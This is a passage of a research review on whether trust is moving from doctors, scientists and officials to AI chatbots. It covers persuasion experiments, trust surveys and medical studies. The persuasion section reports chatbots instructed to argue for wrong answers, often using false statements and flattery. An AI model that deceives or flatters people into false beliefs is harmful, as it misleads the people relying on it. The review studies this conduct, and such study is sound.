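When participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, they consulted the AI less and answered more accurately. With a reminder of the stakes before every question, those who had the chatbot declined 8% of the questions, up from 2% but still far below the 41% among those without it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries do in search engines, and participants again almost never declined to answer.

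Following the advice may have been sensible delegation, although the researchers argue that it can't have been, because the advice was usually wrong. Participants didn't know it was wrong. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on films has some reason to believe one about a turtle, and when the researchers tried stronger models such as GPT-5.5, these often got all but the hardest question right. It is harder to defend how rarely participants admitted ignorance. They did so on about a third of the questions without the advice but hardly ever with it, even though they had no way of checking it.

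### The source or the argument

A person may follow a chatbot because she trusts it as a source or because its argument persuades her. If she trusts the source, an answer without any argument should be enough to convince her, and whoever controls the chatbot can use her trust whatever the answer is. If the argument persuades her, it should be equally persuasive coming from anyone else.

Jones and colleagues tested both on the students described above. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Some students saw only a message from "the LLM Assistant" stating that a wrong answer was correct, and 17% of them switched to it. Others talked for up to five minutes with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to persuade them of the wrong answer, and 42% switched. The researchers estimated that about 3% would have switched by chance.

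The AI may have persuaded people with flattery as well as argument. Across the team's four experiments, it was more likely to succeed when its first message flattered the participant, although the researchers did not vary flattery at random. When the AI argued for a wrong answer, 94% of its conversations contained false statements. A student who doesn't know the physics can follow the reasoning and may feel that it convinced her, but she has to take the chatbot's word for the facts.

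The same difficulty affects the best-known experiments on AI and persuasion. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people talked with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier debunking had failed because the evidence was too general. Believers often know many details about their theory, and a chatbot can respond to each one. According to the Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*, fact-checkers found 99% of a sample of the AI's claims to be true, but few participants could have checked those claims during the conversation.

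A follow-up, *Just the facts* (2025), tested eight versions of the procedure on 1,297 people. According to a summary by the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, the effect comes mainly from the factual content of the replies.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters who seems to be supplying the facts. Some of the 955 participants were told they were talking to an AI and others to an expert, but GPT-4o wrote all the replies. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, with no significant difference between the two groups. Not everyone in the expert group believed what they were told. Later, 45% described their partner as if it were human, and 21% suspected an AI.

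*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result among people who had negative views of COVID-19 vaccines. Participants' confidence in a conspiracy theory about the pandemic fell by 7 points when they thought they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a person. Participants also considered the supposed person more neutral. The researchers had excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left an unusually trusting group. The researchers suggest that the source matters more in health, where people have more at stake, and that opinions of chatbots may have worsened since the earlier study.

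Suspecting a chatbot of political bias weakens its influence but doesn't remove it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. On a scale from 0 to 4, belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among people who had just read that the model was biased against their party. The warned group also wrote longer replies and argued more. The warning can't have destroyed all their trust in the model, so trust may account for more than 28% of the original effect.

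None of these experiments compared an AI with a human expert. Shaw and Nave compared people who had a chatbot with people working alone. In the conspiracy dialogues, each participant talked to only one source, and the "expert" was the same AI labelled as a human. Ballot and colleagues invented a student, a journalist and a trainee social worker. No participant faced conflicting answers from an expert and an AI, as the woman with the sore throat does with her doctor and chatbot.

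Jones and colleagues did use real human advisers in their fourth experiment, but these were other participants recruited online. People agreed with the AI adviser in the end 83% of the time and with the human one 65% of the time. The human advisers' messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending the right answer, the human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One said, for example, that helium lets a balloon defy gravity. Experts in the subject would presumably have compared better with the AI.

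## Surveys of trust in chatbots, doctors, scientists and officials

Opinion surveys let people rate doctors, officials and chatbots side by side, unlike the experiments on wrong answers. Several traditional authorities have lost trust, but mostly before chatbots were widely used, and there is little evidence that AI gained the trust they lost. Some commentators have nonetheless concluded from such surveys that trust is moving from traditional authorities to AI. *Who do you trust more* (2025), a newsletter on technology and society from Project Liberty, describes trust as "flowing away from institutions and toward digital companions".

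### How chatbots rank

The most quoted figures come from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public views on how AI should be governed. Every other month, it surveys people from 50 to 70 countries online in its Global Dialogues. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* draws on four rounds from 2025, each with 986 to 1,065 participants. More people trusted AI chatbots than trusted elected representatives, civil servants, corporations, or faith and community leaders. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher.

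One figure from these surveys, 58%, has been reported in two ways. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% of people trust chatbots more than they trust their elected representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% of participants in the fourth round trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), an article for the company that recruited the participants, also gives separate figures, 58% and 30%. So 58% is almost certainly the share who trust their chatbot, regardless of how much they trust their representatives.

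The separate figures don't show how many people trust the chatbot more than the officials. At least 30% must trust the chatbot but not the officials, since 58 − 28 = 30. If people's two answers were unrelated, the share would be about 42% (0.58 × 0.72). The project came closest to a direct comparison when it asked whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives, and only 37% or 38% agreed.

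The Collective Intelligence Project's reports also give different levels of trust. Agnew, its research director, reports 56.6%, while *People are relying on AI for emotional support*, which combines three rounds, gives 50%.

Some of this variation could be due to sampling. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026), an audit from inside the survey project, found that the surveys reached far too few rural people. Researchers can correct for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups' answers, but the results then depend heavily on a few people. After weighting by country, gender and age, a round of about 1,000 people is only as precise as a random sample of 189, which raises the margin of error for a figure near 50% from about 3 percentage points to about 7.

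The 30-point gap in trust between chatbots and officials is too large to be sampling error. But all the participants had joined an online research panel, and weighting can't correct for that. According to Banks, about half of them used AI daily by choice, and such people probably trust chatbots more than others do.

The wording also matters, because someone who trusts a chatbot to act in her best interests may still think it often gets things wrong. She can also choose her chatbot and stop using it when it annoys her, whereas she may have voted against her representative. The result is better evidence of how people feel about politicians than of whether they would believe a chatbot over an expert, and both kinds of expert on the list ranked above the chatbot.

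### The chatbot and its maker

People trust chatbots much more than the companies that make them. Agnew reports that 34.6% of participants trusted AI companies and 36.9% distrusted them, while only 15.5% distrusted chatbots. The questions were worded differently, with one about whether chatbots would act in people's best interests and the other about whether companies would "do what is right". But the wording probably doesn't explain all of the difference, which is about 20 points for both trust and distrust.

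Many people feel the same way about medicine. They trust their own doctor more than the organisations behind her, perhaps because they have found her helpful. But a doctor can disagree with a health agency and tell her patient so, whereas a chatbot's maker can change the advice the chatbot gives everyone. Anyone who trusts a chatbot but not its maker is therefore, in practice, trusting the maker at least to leave the chatbot's answers alone.

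### Doctors and health agencies

Americans' trust in their own doctors has barely changed since 2024. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,904 adults in August 2026. Of these, 87% were confident that their own doctor, nurse or other main provider gave trustworthy information about public health, compared with 88% in September 2024.

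Confidence in the National Institutes of Health, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) fell from 72–76% during 2024 to 59–64% in 2026. The share of people who were "very confident" in each agency fell by about half. The drop came in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to the presidency and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, took charge of the federal department that oversees all three.

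People seem to have lost more confidence in the agencies' leadership than in medical expertise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,650 adults in February and found that 67% were confident in the agencies' career scientists, while 43% were confident in the agencies' leaders. Even more were confident in two professional bodies, the American Heart Association (82%) and the American Medical Association (73%).

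The February survey also covered cases in which two authorities disagree. The CDC had stopped recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn, while the American Academy of Pediatrics still recommended it. When respondents were asked whose advice they would accept, 42% chose the Academy, 11% chose the CDC, 32% were unsure and 16% would accept neither. Those who did not choose the government agency mostly chose the other group of human experts or neither. The question did not offer a chatbot as an answer, and some of the undecided may well have asked one afterward.

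### The disputed fall in trust in physicians

A much lower figure for trust in doctors circulates widely. *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024) used 24 waves of an internet survey of American adults. According to Medical Economics (2026), it found that 71.5% trusted doctors and hospitals in April 2020, but only 40.1% did by January 2024. In December 2025, when a reporter asked Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, about falling trust in his agency, he cited the study, implying that trust was falling across all of medicine.

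The fall was real, but there are good reasons not to assume it continued after 2024. One is that these percentages count only people with "a lot" of trust. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Appendix* to its August survey compares the two sets of data and finds that this group shrank by 22 points before 2023. The share giving either of the top two answers fell by only 6 points, so most of the people who left the top group moved to the next answer down.

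The fall also looks steeper because it is measured from April 2020, the first spring of the pandemic, when doctors were unusually popular. Gallup recorded the same surge. In its *June Wave 1* (2026), the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the medical system rose from 36% in 2019 to 51% in 2020, then fell to 38% in 2022.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center describes trust in healthcare providers as fairly flat from 2023 onwards, both in its own surveys and in those that Perlis and colleagues used. Trust fell 22 points before 2023, which is less than the published 31-point drop, so it may have fallen further during 2023. But most of the loss came before the public had chatbots, and there is no sign that trust kept falling as people started using them.

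Gallup found that trust in "the medical system" was 28% in June 2026, down from 36% two years earlier and lower than in any of its polls since 1998. The phrase covers insurers, hospital bills and drug companies as well as doctors, so people can lose faith in the system while still trusting their own doctor.

### Scientists, the press and the clergy

Americans' trust in scientists fell early in the pandemic and has held steady since. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ confidence in scientists* (2026), 77% of adults have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's best interests. That is down from 87% in April 2020, but the decline had ended by December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release. Much of it came from Republicans, whose confidence fell by 22 points in those 20 months. Pew also asks about seven other groups, including journalists, business leaders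 and elected officials. Confidence in all eight groups fell between 2020 and 2023, and it has not fallen further for any of them since.

Gallup's figures go back further. The table gives the percentage of Americans with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in each institution. The June 2022 poll was the last before ChatGPT appeared.

| Institution | 1998 | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
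| Church or organised religion | 59 | 42 | 31 | 33 |
| Medical system | 40 | 51 | 38 | 28 |
| Public schools | 37 | 41 | 28 | 27 |
| Newspapers | 33 | 24 | 16 | 17 |
| Television news | 34 | 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Congress | 28 | 13 | 7 | 9 |
| Large technology companies | not asked | 32 | 26 | 20 |

Confidence in organised religion, newspapers, television news and Congress fell a great deal between 1998 and 2022. It has not fallen further for any of them since, although each poll has a margin of error of 4 points and the small gains may be chance. Confidence in higher education similarly fell from 57% in 2015 to 36% in 2023, and was 38% in 2026. Since 2022, confidence has clearly fallen in only two institutions in the table, including the technology industry, which makes the chatbots. If AI were reducing trust in the clergy and the press, one would expect confidence in them to have fallen faster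 after 2022.

Trust in government has not collapsed elsewhere either. The OECD finds that 40% of people across its mostly rich member countries trust their national government and 43% do not. Average trust declined slightly between 2021 and 2023 and has since stabilised.

### Trust in people one knows

Axios' *Global trust data finds our shared reality is collapsing* summarises a 2026 survey of more than 37,500 people in 28 countries by the public relations firm Edelman. Over five years, trust in national government leaders fell by 16 points and trust in major news organisations by 11. Trust in neighbours, family and friends and trust in coworkers each rose by 11 points, and trust in "my CEO" rose by 9. These figures suggest an overall shift in trust from officials and journalists to people respondents know, but the survey did not follow individuals, so the people who lost trust in journalists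 may not be the ones who came to trust their coworkers more.

The pattern doesn't hold for health. Edelman's *Trust and Health* (2026) surveyed 16,009 people in 16 countries on whom they trusted to tell the truth about health issues. Trust in friends and family fell 9 points in a year, to 64%, the largest drop of any group. Trust in "my CEO" fell 8 points. Trust in doctors fell only 2 points, to 80%, the highest of any group and ahead of medical scientists at 73%.

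In the same survey, 64% of respondents said that an untrained person who knows how to use AI can do at least one of five tasks at least as well as a health professional. The total is high because picking any one task was enough to be counted. The most popular task was answering general health questions, which 37% picked. Only 17% picked diagnosing an illness, and in Britain and the United States 9% did.

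Edelman also has some of the best survey evidence on whether AI gains influence at doctors' expense. It asked people in 13 countries whether they believed six contested health claims, such as that raw milk is healthier than pasteurised, and then who had influenced their own health decisions:

| Contested claims believed | Influenced by AI platforms | Influenced by my doctor | Trust my doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
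| None | 13% | 80% | 79% |
| One or two | 25% | 84% | 82% |
| Three or more | 46% | 80% | 78% |

AI influenced more than three times as many people in the last group as in the first, while doctors influenced just as many in both. This fits Weisz's point that authority is not a fixed quantity. People who believe many contested claims seem to add AI to a long list of advisers rather than replace their doctor with it.

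However, about six in ten people in the last group said that in the past year they had disregarded their provider's guidance in favour of advice from friends, family or social media, even though nearly eight in ten trusted their doctor to tell the truth about health. Many patients evidently trust their doctor but still overrule her, so steady trust ratings could hide a real loss of deference.

### More use, less trust

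Trust in AI has recently been falling in the United States. If people were shifting their trust to AI, it should be rising. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents data from the polling company Morning Consult showing that 36% of 1,048 American adults did not trust AI at all in May 2026, up from 27% the previous August. Only 37% trusted it "a lot" or "some".

The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Morning Consult measures net trust in AI brands by subtracting the share of people who distrust each brand from the share who trust it. The average for ten leading brands rose from about 6 points in early 2025 to 12 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. On average, 58% of people had no opinion of a given brand, so these views could still change a good deal.

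People may use a chatbot they distrust because it is quick and free, or because others expect them to. In the surveys behind *How the World Lives with AI*, 75% of employees said they were expected to use AI at work at least weekly. Reliance can therefore grow while trust shrinks, and a company that controls a widely used chatbot can influence people who say they don't trust the chatbot.

Americans are unusually wary of AI. Laughlin reports that net trust in ChatGPT is 80 points in Nigeria and 73 in India, but 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. Over the year to April 2026, it rose in 12 of the 15 countries for which he shows a change and fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia. This helps explain why the American polls differ from the Collective Intelligence Project's results, since a sample spread across the world's regions in proportion to population contains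 relatively few people from English-speaking countries. The best long-running data on doctors, scientists and clergy come from the United States, so authority could be moving faster in places where nobody has measured it for as long.

### What would show that AI was the cause

None of these surveys can show that AI caused anyone to lose trust in a doctor or a scientist. Most compare the average answers of different people in different years, so when an average falls, the data don't show whether the people who lost trust were the ones who started using chatbots. Other events in the same period could also have affected trust, especially the pandemic and the change of leadership at the American health agencies.

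Even surveys that ask the same person about AI and about doctors have trouble separating cause from effect. If heavy chatbot users trusted their doctors less, the chatbot might have lowered their trust, or they might have started using it because they already distrusted doctors. A misdiagnosis, a long waiting list or a high bill might also have led to both the distrust and the chatbot use.

Steady averages don't prove that AI has had no effect, either. If a fifth of adults used chatbots heavily and this cut their confidence in their own doctor by 10 points, the national figure would fall by only 2 points. A fall of that size could easily go unnoticed in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's August survey, which has a margin of error of 3.2 points.

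A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, would do better. Researchers would record everyone's trust in their doctor before some of them took up chatbots, and then compare how the two groups changed:

estimated effect = (change among people who took up chatbots) − (change among people who did not)

If confidence fell from 80% to 74% among new users and from 80% to 78% among everyone else, the estimate would be −4 points. Events that affect both groups equally, such as a scandal at a health agency, cancel out. With several survey waves, researchers could also check whether people lose trust before or after they start using chatbots.

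The Annenberg Public Policy Center has surveyed a panel repeatedly since April 2021, and 1,650 of its 2,498 members took part in the 28th wave. The center has had to recruit replacements for people who dropped out. Dropout is a problem for any long-running panel because those who leave may trust experts less than those who stay.

Even a good panel can't rule out that a misdiagnosis both sent someone to a chatbot and lowered her trust in her doctor. To do that, researchers would need to add an experiment, such as offering a random half of the panel a free chatbot subscription and some help using it. If the offer raised regular use by 20 percentage points and lowered confidence in people's own doctors by 1 point, the implied effect on those who took up chatbots because of the offer would be a drop of 1/0.2, or 5 points. This assumes that the offer affects trust only by getting people to use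 the chatbot.

With confidence near 87%, the experiment would need roughly 18,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 percentage point. Using each person's earlier answers, or a scale from 0 to 100, would reduce that number considerably. Researchers should also record actual chatbot use, because people remember it badly, and ask about doctors and chatbots in the same words.

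The most useful addition would be a question about conflicting advice, like the one on newborns and hepatitis B. Researchers could ask every year whose advice people would take if their doctor said they didn't need an antibiotic and a chatbot said they did. If a growing share chose the chatbot, especially among those who received the free subscription, that would be much better evidence of a shift in authority than any ranking of whom people trust.

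## Medicine: patients and doctors who consult chatbots

About a third of American adults now ask chatbots about their health, although most people still trust and see their own doctors. Doctors consult AI too, and one American state lets an AI system write prescriptions. Researchers have run experiments on both patients and doctors, so medicine offers better evidence than most fields on what happens when an AI's advice competes with a professional's.

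### Who asks, and what they do next

KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March. In the previous year, 32% had asked an AI tool about their physical or mental health, while 80% had sought health information from a professional and 68% from a search engine. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a similar share, 34%, from a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June.

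The use of AI for health information is spreading beyond young people. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found in *AI Changing How Americans Access Health Information* that about a quarter of adults had used AI for this purpose. Its follow-up, *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, found that the biggest increases since then were among first-time users and adults aged 45 and over.

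In the Pew survey, a quarter of all adults said they used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. More people take a doctor's diagnosis to a chatbot than ask it whether they need a doctor. A survey of more than 5,500 adults by Gallup and the nonprofit West Health (2026) also found that over half of recent users researched health questions with AI before or after seeing a doctor.

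Most users turn to AI for quick advice rather than because they think it knows more than a doctor. In KFF's poll, 65% of users said wanting quick advice was a major reason. Only 18% said a major reason was that the information seemed as reliable as a provider's, though another 47% called this a minor reason.

KFF also found that 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, while 42% of those who had asked about their mental health followed up with a mental health professional. Since 29% of all adults had asked about their physical health, roughly 12% of adults asked and did not follow up. Most of the adults under 30 who asked did not follow up (21% of the age group, out of the 36% who asked).

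Not all of these people skipped a visit they would otherwise have made. Someone who asks how long a cold lasts never needed an appointment. But PBS describes an assistant principal, sometimes working 70-hour weeks, who asks ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot whether to take time off to see a doctor about an ailment or just monitor it. She gets advice from them that a nurse might otherwise give by telephone. This advice can keep her from seeing a doctor without contradicting one, an effect that a poll about whom she trusts would not measure.

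Cost and access explain part of the demand. In KFF's poll, 19% of users said that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason for using AI for health, which works out to about 6% of all adults. Another major reason, cited by 18% of users and 38% of those under 30, was having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Yet the Pew survey found that people with high incomes were much more likely to use chatbots for health than people with low incomes (48% against 28%). One would expect the opposite if people used chatbots mainly because they couldn't afford doctors.

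Neither survey reports how many patients rejected a doctor's advice because a chatbot disagreed. The figures suggest that most users consult AI in addition to a doctor, and that the most likely exceptions are young adults and people seeking help with their mental health.

### How lay readers judge the answers

Patients who check a doctor's advice against a chatbot need to be able to tell good answers from bad ones. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether lay readers can. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer 150 questions that people had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors answer medical questions. Four physicians graded the AI's answers and put 56% in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group.

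In one experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with answers and did not know who had written them:

| Source of the answer | Readers who called it valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Readers rated the accurate AI answers significantly more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers, and rated the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors'. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly. Another group guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and was right about half the time.

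The study's title overstates these results. An answer in the "low accuracy" group could still be right, because the group included answers that one physician called accurate and the other three rated "maybe". The doctors' answers were short website posts, some full of misspellings, and readers found them harder to understand. In a consulting room, a doctor can explain herself and ask questions. The readers were also only imagining being the patient. Still, they rated doubtful AI answers nearly the same as reliable ones, so a patient probably can't judge whether to believe an answer by how it reads.

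### Why a good model may not help its user

A patient who consults a chatbot has to describe her problem and judge the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied the whole process with 1,298 British adults in 2024. Each participant received one or two of ten everyday scenarios, such as a persistent headache, with details of the patient's life and medical history. Participants named the conditions that might be relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

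The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as that of Britain's National Health Service.

The chatbots did not improve people's decisions. Participants chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between any chatbot group and the control group. Chatbot users were worse at naming a relevant condition, doing so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of about 47% if chatbot users succeeded a third of the time.

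The same models did very well when the researchers gave them the full text of each scenario:

| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

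The second row has about a quarter fewer correct answers than the first, largely because the model didn't have the facts it needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. Participants added more symptoms later in just seven of these. A doctor would have asked about other symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which invited narrow replies.

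About half of what remained was lost between the conversation and the final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose among the suggestions barely better than chance. The chatbots were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

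Shaw and Nave's participants copied most of a chatbot's wrong answers, whereas Bean and colleagues' participants disregarded many correct ones. The form of the advice may explain the difference. People can adopt a single answer to a puzzle, but a list of possible illnesses leaves users to choose with little basis for doing so. If Bean and colleagues' participants had copied every condition the chatbot mentioned, about two-thirds of their answers would have counted as correct, because the researchers did not penalise wrong guesses. Outside an experiment, a patient who accepted every suggestion would often worry about illnesses she didn't have.

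*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) says that most tests start from a case somebody has already written up, with the important facts selected, while a real consultation starts with a patient who doesn't know what to mention. It calls the stage these tests miss the preformulation gap, and proposes testing whether a chatbot asks key questions before answering, corrects a patient's unsafe plans, and leaves a record that a clinician can use. An AI playing the patient is no substitute for real people in such tests. When Bean and colleagues tried it, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their scores did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

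Newer models know more medicine, but most tests of them still don't involve patients. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases, 28 of them emergencies. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised all 28 emergencies, and Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 27. But across all the cases, GPT-5 chose the right level of urgency only 45.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 59.8%, and on average they overestimated urgency. Overestimating is safer for a patient than underestimating, but it could fill emergency departments with people who don't need to be there. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) adds that the way researchers set up a test affects how badly a model seems to do.

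Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether users would benefit. The 2024 models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the facts, so more medical knowledge would recover few of the lost answers. A model that interviews patients well could recover many of them.

### Doctors who consult AI

An early trial found that access to a language model helped doctors little, though they ought to get more out of one than patients do, because they know which symptoms matter and can judge a list of possible diagnoses. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a model on top of their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model had a median score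 of 76%, against 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Many of the physicians with access must have ignored good advice or failed to get it out of the model.

Other researchers have tested how bad AI advice affects doctors. The randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gave six invented cases to 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* explains that consulting GPT-4o was optional and that about 70% did so. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors.

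In a trial described by the newsletter AI-Rx, physicians who received error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 14 points lower. The newsletter attributes the drop to "AI exposure", which is misleading because both groups had the AI. Without an unaided group, the trial can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. A different experiment, with 223 health professionals, also measured how they performed without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect support made them significantly less accurate than they were on their own.

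Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, and its 30% error rate is presumably higher than any hospital would accept. But even the very experienced readers did badly, although they had learned to read mammograms without such a system. Radiologists who train with AI from the start may never acquire as much independent skill.

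The best evidence on open disagreement between doctors and AI comes from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. After answering each question, they saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. CORA used Meta's open-weight model Llama 4 Scout. The physicians then rated whether the citations supported CORA's answer, and could change their own answers.

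Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without AI, so reconsideration may account for some of the gain. Physicians adopted the AI's answer 64% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and abandoned their own answer 35% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. They evidently told good advice from bad quite often, and did not replace their own judgment with the AI's in the way preemption would require.

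Citations weakened this judgment. When physicians had the right answer and saw no support for the AI's wrong one, they gave up their answer in 2 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one citation supported the wrong answer, they gave it up in 15 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed to have support may also have been harder to detect. Still, doctors learn to defer to published evidence, so a respectable reference can make an AI's mistake more credible to them. Telling doctors to check the sources won't fully solve this, because these physicians had just read and rated them.

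### How others judge a doctor who uses AI

A doctor who openly uses AI may lose some trust, even when the AI improves her answers. In a further experiment, Shekar and colleagues told readers that the answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor with AI assistance. These labels had little effect on most ratings, but readers found the accurate AI answers significantly more trustworthy when they were attributed to a doctor alone than to a doctor with AI assistance.

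Doctors seem to be harsher on AI than patients are. Six physicians who did not know which answers came from AI rated the AI's and doctors' answers about equally. Three who did know rated the AI's answers lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. This is weak evidence of bias, because there were only nine raters and each group had different people. But it fits a November 2026 survey in which patients accepted AI-driven decisions more readily than doctors did, provided that a human kept oversight (covered in Thompson, 2026, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*).

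Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, reports that 72% of American adults consider it extremely or very important that a provider tells them about using AI in their care. Doctors who expect disclosure to lower their standing have a reason to use AI without telling patients. If many doctors do this, patients will credit them with judgments that partly came from AI, and doctors will keep their reputations while contributing less to the decisions.

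### Utah lets an AI prescribe

Doctors' authority also rests on law. A pharmacist fills a prescription because a licensed person wrote it, whether or not the patient trusts that person's judgment. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes it as the first of its kind. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications, but a renewal continues a clinician's earlier decision.

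Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Human review loosens in three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
- From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The physician moves from making decisions to checking them. In both kinds of review, physicians catch only the mistakes they recognise, and those who approve prescriptions have already seen the AI's suggestion, like the radiologists in the mammogram experiment. The early stages may also end before rare mistakes appear. If the AI makes a harmful error with one patient in 500, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%, among the first 100 patients and about 63% among the first 500. This risk may be acceptable for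 mild skin treatments, but the same schedule would be hard to defend for heart drugs.

The state has given up less authority than the headlines suggest. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts twelve months and relaxes specified rules only for the service described in the company's proposal. It states that it is not an endorsement, and people who suffer physical harm can still seek remedies under any law it doesn't waive. Doctors also remain the standard, since they check the AI and are not scored against it.

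Even so, pharmacists can act on the AI's prescriptions, which gives it a little of what Starr called social authority before the public has granted it any cultural authority. Cultural authority might come later, if patients get used to the service and nothing goes badly wrong. Control over who may practise is also shifting slightly, since a state office for AI made this decision together with the licensing division.

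### Access, cost and accuracy

The case for letting AI take over some of doctors' work is strongest where no doctor is available. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month, and general chatbots answer at any hour, often for free. NORC found slightly higher trust in AI for health information among people without regular access to care, who may reasonably compare it with having nobody to ask. AI can also be accurate. The 2024 models nearly always named a relevant condition when given a full description, and CORA corrected far more of the dermatologists' answers than it made worse. Doctors make mistakes too, and a patient who waits three weeks for an appointment may be harmed by the delay.

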